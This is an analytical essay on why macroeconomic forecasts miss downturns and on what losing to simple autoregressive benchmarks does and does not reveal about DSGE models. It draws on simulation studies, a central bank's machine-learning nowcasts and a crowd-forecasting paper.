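Published forecasts are least accurate when the economy turns. Victor Zarnowitz's *Has Macro Forecasting Failed?* reviews the records of American forecasters, whose forecasts of annual real GNP growth missed by an average of 1.2 percentage points. That is close to the 1.3 points quoted for the IMF's recent forecasts for advanced economies, though the countries and years differ. The forecasters greatly overestimated growth in 1982, when a severe downturn cut short a weak recovery, and underestimated it in the strong years of 1983, 1984 and 1988.

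The ECB acknowledges that the vast majority of models, including its own short-term ones, missed the timing and depth of the Great Recession and then forecast a stronger recovery than occurred. Economists' explanations at the time included changes in the relationships between economic variables and data so extreme that they violated the models' assumptions.

In 2019, Andrew Brigden of Fathom Consulting checked the IMF's forecasts against 469 national downturns since 1988. The IMF had forecast four of them by the spring of the year before the downturn, and 111 (24%) by the spring of the year itself.

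Some of this shortfall in predicted contractions is unavoidable. Suppose a country's annual growth averages 2% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a forecaster uses past GDP as well as possible. In the spring of the year before, past GDP is almost no help in predicting the year's growth, so the forecast is always close to 2% and never below zero. By the spring of the year itself, carry-over and momentum account for about half the variance in growth (with φ = 0.4). The forecasts then have a standard deviation of about 1.05 points and fall below zero in about 3% of years, while growth itself falls below zero in about 9%. Even this forecaster would predict only a third as many contractions as occur, so the IMF's 24% is not as poor a result as it seems.

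Forecasters are slow to revise their GDP forecasts, even in recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Forecasters usually recognized that a recession year would differ from other years, but they misjudged the size of the recession by a wide margin until the year was almost over. They cut their forecasts faster in recession years than in others, but still not fast enough. If they had fully used each month's news, one cut would not have helped predict the next. Private and official forecasts were virtually identical, so consulting both would have helped little.

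### A machine and a crowd

Estimates of the current quarter depend mostly on reading early data well, which suits machine learning. The Czech National Bank has compared its economists' live forecasts with those of a random forest since 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), which reports on a speech published in November. Both forecast quarterly GDP growth on the same day and with the same data, including weekly figures for electricity use and truck traffic. The random forest averages 1,000 simple models, each of which sees a random part of the data. The economists could use all of the bank's models and their own judgement. Their average error was 0.21 percentage points, and the random forest's was 0.22.

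The comparison covers at most 15 quarters. If the errors are normally distributed, an average over so few quarters is uncertain by about 0.04 points, four times the gap between the machine and the economists. The two performed about equally well, and the data can't show which is better. The bank's governor predicted that the machine would soon be ahead. Comparing both with AR(1) forecasts for the same quarters would show how much either improves on a simple benchmark.

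Machine learning did better in an earlier test. *Random Forest as a Model for Czech Forecasting* (Gawthorpe, 2021) found that a random forest beat the one-step-ahead forecasts of both the central bank and the finance ministry. The two tests differ in their data and years, but hindsight may also have helped the random forest, because it was built after the period it forecast.

*The Wisdom of the Crowd?* (Meyer, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2026), an Atlanta Fed working paper from October, compared chief financial officers' forecasts of GDP growth with those in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The CFOs disagreed with each other about three times as much as the professionals did, and their individual errors were larger, but their average forecast was about as accurate as the professionals'.

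To see how much averaging helped, the researchers drew random groups of different sizes from the same quarter's answers. A group 1% larger had an error about 0.17% smaller, so doubling the group cut the error by about 11%. If everyone's mistakes had been independent, doubling it would have cut the error by 29%.

The gap between those two figures gives a rough idea of how much the executives' mistakes had in common. If each person's error is a shared part with variance s² plus a personal part with variance v², then a group of n has

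RMSE = √(s² + v²/n)

and a 1% larger group lowers the RMSE by half of the personal part's share of the squared error, in percent. A fall of 0.17% means that the personal part was about a third of the total for groups of the sizes tested. The other two-thirds came from mistakes that the executives made together, and asking more of them would not have removed those.

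## What losing to a simple benchmark shows about a model

Economists often judge whether a model's theory is right by whether the model forecasts better than an AR(1). Structural models of GDP lose this comparison often enough for the practice to matter, as the agent-based model in *BeforeIT.jl* did in many EU countries.

Real data can't show whether these conclusions are sound, because nobody knows the true model of a real economy. In a simulation, researchers choose the true model, so they can count how often it loses to the benchmark and how often a false model wins.

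### How often the true model loses

Minford, Xu and Zhou (2015), in *How good are out of sample forecasting tests on DSGE models?*, treated the Smets–Wouters model with its published US parameters as the true economy and simulated 1,000 histories of 200 quarters each. They forecast the last 67 quarters of each history with the true model and with a VAR(1). They estimated all the VAR's coefficients from the data up to each forecast, but gave the true model the right structural parameters and re-estimated only how its shocks behave over time.

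In one history out of 20, the true model's RMSE for GDP growth four quarters ahead was at least 8.4% higher than the VAR's. The scoring period was slightly longer than the 1992–2007 backtest of the same model on real data, so even a perfect model can lose by that much through bad luck.

Wins were just as hard to establish. The true model forecast growth significantly better than the VAR, at the 5% level, in 6.3% of the histories at four quarters and 8.7% at eight. A model as accurate as the VAR would appear significantly better in 5%. An insignificant win on 15 years of data, the usual result for a DSGE model against an autoregression, is therefore very weak evidence against the theory.

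The researchers then made false versions of the model by alternately raising and lowering its coefficients by the same percentage. For growth four quarters ahead, a version with coefficients off by 1% was no more accurate than the VAR on average. Coefficients estimated from real data are much less precise than that, so even an economist with the right theory should expect the VAR to forecast better some of the time.

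### How false a model can be and still win

The VAR was easier to beat at longer horizons. Eight quarters ahead, the model's coefficients could be wrong by up to 15% before the VAR gave better growth forecasts on average. For growth, inflation and the interest rate together, the break-even point was 7% at four quarters and 15% at eight.

The table shows how often a forecast test would reject a false version of the model. The test rejects a version if its error relative to the VAR's is larger than the true model's would be in 95% of histories. The last column is for a test that uses no forecasts.

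| Coefficients wrong by | Growth, 4 quarters | Growth, 8 quarters | Three series, 4 quarters | Three series, 8 quarters | In-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (true model) | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 10% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 20% |
| 3% | 23% | 5% | 9% | 5% | 52% |
| 7% | 43% | 5% | 23% | 7% | 99% |
| 10% | 52% | 6% | 36% | 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 58% | 11% | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| 20% | 50% | 61% | 100% | 91% | 100% |

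Eight quarters ahead, growth forecasts from a model that is 10% false are almost indistinguishable from those of the true model. The test was even weaker against a VAR with two lags. Using growth forecasts four quarters ahead, it detected a model that was 10% false in only 23% of histories.

Minford and colleagues think the estimated shocks hide the model's mistakes. Suppose a wrong parameter makes the model's consumption equation come out 0.3 points too low every quarter. A DSGE modeller counts whatever the equations leave unexplained as a shock, so the estimates will include a consumption shock of +0.3 each quarter. The modeller then fits a process to the shocks, finds that they persist, and carries most of the 0.3 into the next forecast, which is nearly right although the equation is wrong. This also explains why the rejection rate in the first column falls at the end, since the re-estimated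 shocks can by chance offset more of a larger mistake.

The in-sample test, called indirect inference, is much better at rejecting false models. The researcher simulates the model many times, fits a small VAR to each simulated history, and checks whether the VAR fitted to the actual data resembles the simulated ones. Larger shocks don't help a false model pass, because they make its simulated histories less like the real one. Minford and colleagues argue that a model that passes this test will almost certainly also beat a VAR at forecasting. That holds in an experiment where one version of the model is exactly true and the others have the same equations with different coefficients. The experiment doesn't cover models that leave out a whole mechanism, as the Smets–Wouters model left out banks.

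Minford and colleagues report that the indirect inference test strongly rejects the Smets–Wouters model on real US data. Yet in the backtest by Gürkaynak and co-authors, the same model's error for growth four quarters ahead was 32% lower than a three-series VAR's. That gap is much larger than the true model's average lead in the simulation, which was close to zero at that horizon. One likely reason is that the real VAR had less data and faced relationships that changed over time. *Fitting Dynamically Misspecified Models* (2024) uses a different test, which doesn't reject the model as a whole but does reject its fit for consumption, where the model under-predicts contractions. The test rejects the whole model once the risk premium shock, one of its seven shocks, is removed.

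### Forecasting with the labels swapped

Minford and colleagues deliberately made the model false and left the data unchanged. In *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, McDonald and Shalizi (2022) instead gave the Smets–Wouters model its seven data series under the wrong names, so that, for example, it received hours worked as inflation and investment as hours worked.

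There are 5,040 ways to assign seven data series to a model's seven variables, and only one is correct. Researchers estimated the model under every assignment on 200 quarters of data, up to early 2006, and forecast the next 51 quarters. They scored each forecast against the series actually assigned to that variable, even when the variable's name didn't match.

| How the assignments were scored | Swaps that beat the correct assignment |
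|---|---|
| Squared forecast error, as an average percentage change across the seven series | 38% |
| Squared forecast error divided by each series' variance, then averaged | 51% |
| Probability that the model gave to the later data | 8% |
| Fit to the data used for estimation, including the prior | 0% |

If the names carried no information, about half of the swaps would beat the correct assignment, and by the second measure about half did. The correct names did better on the third measure, beating 92% of the swaps. That measure also takes account of how the series move together and how uncertain the forecasts were, and economic theory should help with both.

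The model forecast output especially badly. With the correct names, the mean squared error for quarterly growth in output per person was 2.32, an RMSE of about 1.5 percentage points. In three of the best swaps it was between 0.33 and 0.42, an RMSE of about 0.6. McDonald and Shalizi picked these swaps after seeing the results, which exaggerates the gap but doesn't affect the shares in the table. In the best assignments, output was seldom in its own role, and wages often took its place.

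An RMSE of 1.5 points is about three times what other researchers found for this model. The recession of 2008–09 accounts for some of the difference, but the swaps were tested on the same recession. The hours series is another possible cause. Smets and Wouters multiply average weekly hours by employment to get total hours, and Edge and Gürkaynak print the same formula. The formula in McDonald and Shalizi's appendix divides by employment instead, which may be a misprint. If their program also divided, the model was given a faulty series even under the correct names, which made it easier for the swaps to beat. McDonald and Shalizi also say they couldn't explain why their parameter estimates differ so much from the original ones. Their estimate of the capital share, for example, was 0.28 instead of 0.19. The figures of 38% and 51% may therefore exaggerate how little the names matter.

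Even a share of 8% casts doubt on the claim that good forecasts confirm the theory, because it means the model forecast better with hundreds of nonsensical arrangements of the data series than with the correct one. Persistent shocks can also explain this result. Seven flexible shock processes can track almost any seven series, so much of the forecast may not depend on the economic meaning of the equations. Many of the estimated parameters, including some that describe tastes and technology, hardly changed when the series were swapped. The prior ranges, which stayed the same throughout, probably determined those estimates more than the data did.

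### How much data the estimates need

McDonald and Shalizi also tested the Smets–Wouters model under ideal conditions, using data simulated from the model itself. They re-estimated its parameters on samples of 25 to 275 years, starting the search at the true values, and repeated this 100 times.

Forecast errors fell until the sample reached about 100 years, then levelled off slightly above the errors made with the true parameters. Only the forecasts of hours worked became as accurate as those made with the true parameters. Some parameter estimates were far off even with 275 years of data. The estimated response of labour supply to wages was about 93% too low, and the data contained almost no information about how closely wages follow past inflation. Parameters estimated on 250 years of data kept fitting better than is possible in the long run until the sample reached about 12,000 years.

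With 100 years of data, the model's forecasts were nearly as good as they could be, so the results don't support McDonald and Shalizi's conclusion that it can't forecast even with centuries of data. They support a narrower conclusion, that the parameters were estimated badly, which hardly affected the forecasts. A forecasting contest is therefore a poor way to find out whether the parameters are right. The United States has less than 80 years of quarterly GDP figures, and most countries have far less.

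Short samples also favour simple benchmarks over richer statistical models. Costantini, Gunter and Kunst (2014), in *Forecast combinations in a DSGE-VAR lab*, generated data from a DSGE-VAR for the euro area, in which the DSGE model typically had about 87% of the weight. They then forecast GDP with four methods that were all wrong by design:

- an autoregression for GDP alone
- a VAR with GDP and inflation
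- a VAR with GDP and the interest rate
- a factor model that condenses the nine other series into three factors

GDP in this artificial economy depends on interest rates, wages and investment. With as few as 40 quarters of data, the autoregression was the most accurate and the factor model was extremely poor. The factor model became the most accurate only at around 100 quarters, or later under a rule that allows more lags. The autoregression's wins in short samples therefore show only that 10 or 15 years of data are too few to estimate how GDP depends on those variables.

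The same methods gave different results on US data for 1955–2013. The factor model improved as the sample grew to about 100 quarters and then got worse, while the autoregression did surprisingly well on long samples. Costantini and colleagues think this is because the links between series change more over time than GDP's relationship to its own past values. A structural model faces the same problem, but they didn't test one as a forecaster.

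### When policy leaves little to forecast

Edge and Gürkaynak found that DSGE, BVAR and Federal Reserve staff forecasts all had little skill in 1992–2006, but they don't count this against the DSGE model. They argue that a central bank that does its job well removes predictable movements in the economy and leaves only surprises, so every forecast fails whether or not its model is right.

Suppose GDP normally grows by 0.5% a quarter. The central bank sees that weak exports will take 0.3 points off next quarter's growth, so it cuts interest rates enough to add 0.3 points. Growth then comes out at 0.5%, plus or minus the effect of anything unforeseen. The table compares the true model with three others.

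| Model | Effect of weak exports | Effect of the rate cut | Growth forecast with the cut | Growth forecast without the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Constant average growth | none | none | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Both effects too weak | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Rate effect too strong | −0.3 | +0.6 | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The first three models give the same forecast and have the same RMSE, but only one is right. Edge and Gürkaynak even suggest that the DSGE model's poor record could count in its favour, because the model implies that strong monetary policy leaves little to predict.

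The argument is stronger for inflation than for GDP. In the Smets–Wouters model, the central bank can't hold prices, wages and output steady all at once, so some movements in output remain predictable. Even if the gap between output and its normal level were unpredictable, growth might still be predictable. Edge and Gürkaynak suggest simulating the model under different policy rules to measure how predictable growth should be, but leave that for later work. One of the Cardiff experiments comes close to this. When Minford and colleagues made almost all shocks fade immediately, tests of growth forecasts four quarters ahead rejected a model that was 15% false in only 5.4% of simulated histories, about as often as they rejected the true model. Tests of forecasts eight quarters ahead still rejected the false model in 46%.

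Ricardo Reis, in a published comment on Edge and Gürkaynak, notes that the model's errors were large and persistent when growth and inflation fell sharply after 2008. If good policy explained the earlier lack of predictability, policy must suddenly have stopped working. Reis thinks it more likely that bigger shocks exposed faults the model had all along.

The argument also implies that forecasts from such a period can't support the DSGE model, because, as Edge and Gürkaynak accept, a wrong model such as constant average growth implies the same unpredictability. A theory that never forecasts better than a rule of thumb needs some other kind of evidence. McDonald and Shalizi go further, arguing that a model which gets cause and effect right should also forecast well. With known parameters, such a model should do at least as well as the rule of thumb, but in the example above it only ties, and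 with estimated parameters it can do worse.

Christopher Sims, in a second comment, sees more support for the model in the same results. Sims argues that a forecast is poor only if a better one was available at the time, and the constant that matched the DSGE model came from an average nobody could have known then. Interest rates also moved in partly predictable ways during those years, and the DSGE model forecast them reasonably well. Since the model implies that rates affect the economy strongly, a serious mistake about that effect would have produced bad forecasts of growth and inflation. Forecasts would therefore reveal a mistake like the one in the last row of the table, but not those in the second and third rows. The BVAR, which contains no theory, forecast interest rates about as well as the DSGE model did.

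### Forecasting and policy questions

A central bank needs the last column of the table when it sets interest rates. An AR(1) can't produce that column because it contains no interest rate, and a VAR that does contain one has the problem Lucas raised. In the example, growth is 0.5% plus noise whether the bank has just cut rates or raised them, so a regression on a long history would show that rates have no effect. The bank would conclude that it could stop responding to weak exports, and growth would fall to 0.2% the next time they weakened.

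Reis illustrates the same distinction with a real decision. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates much faster than the Smets–Wouters model had forecast. Reis ran the model with and without the extra cuts. In the run without them, GDP shrank by 0.2–0.3% a quarter for most of 2002 and 2003, whereas actual growth was close to zero by his measure. The model could not have forecast the attacks, but Reis could still use it to estimate the effect of the extra cuts. He compares this to a study of a school reform, which nobody judges by its forecast of national test scores.

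But any structural model will give an answer to such a question, including the one in the table with both effects too weak. That model would forecast as well as the true one, but the bank would conclude from it that a rate cut adds 0.1 points instead of 0.3. This could happen in practice. In McDonald and Shalizi's simulations, an estimate of labour supply that is 93% too low barely harms the forecasts. A model with that estimate would still badly understate how many more hours people work after a tax cut. Reis thinks DSGE models excel at policy questions, but he also regards their poor forecasts as a strong hint that their policy answers may be unreliable.

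*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) tests the strengths and weaknesses of structural models in simulated economies. Forecasting methods trained only on data from normal times did badly when the policy rule changed. A simple neural network's error under the new rule fell from 1.18 to 0.06 once its training data included examples from a DSGE model under other rules. The DSGE model was correct by construction in that test, a guarantee no central bank has. After very large shocks, a simplified, linear version of the DSGE model had an error of 0.80, about twice the neural network's 0.37.

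Economists at the European Central Bank had the same difficulty after the pandemic. *Still fit for purpose?* (Ciccarelli and Kornprobst, 2026) describes how they re-ran their projections with the actual paths of energy prices, interest rates and exchange rates. The models still underestimated the rise in inflation, so wrong assumptions about these inputs couldn't fully explain the error. Linear equations, estimated mostly on years of low inflation, had understated how much of a large price shock firms pass on. A 10% rise in energy and food prices raises other consumer prices by 0.09% in a linear model, and by 0.12% to 0.22% in the newer non-linear model, depending on the state of the economy.

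ECB staff now compare their models' responses to interest-rate and commodity-price shocks with estimates from the research literature. Reis recommended such checks in 2010, along with comparisons against natural experiments and separate studies of each mechanism. They test the effects that policymakers rely on, which a forecast comparison with an AR(1) does only indirectly. But they depend on the quality of the outside estimates, since economists can't re-run a recession with a different interest rate.
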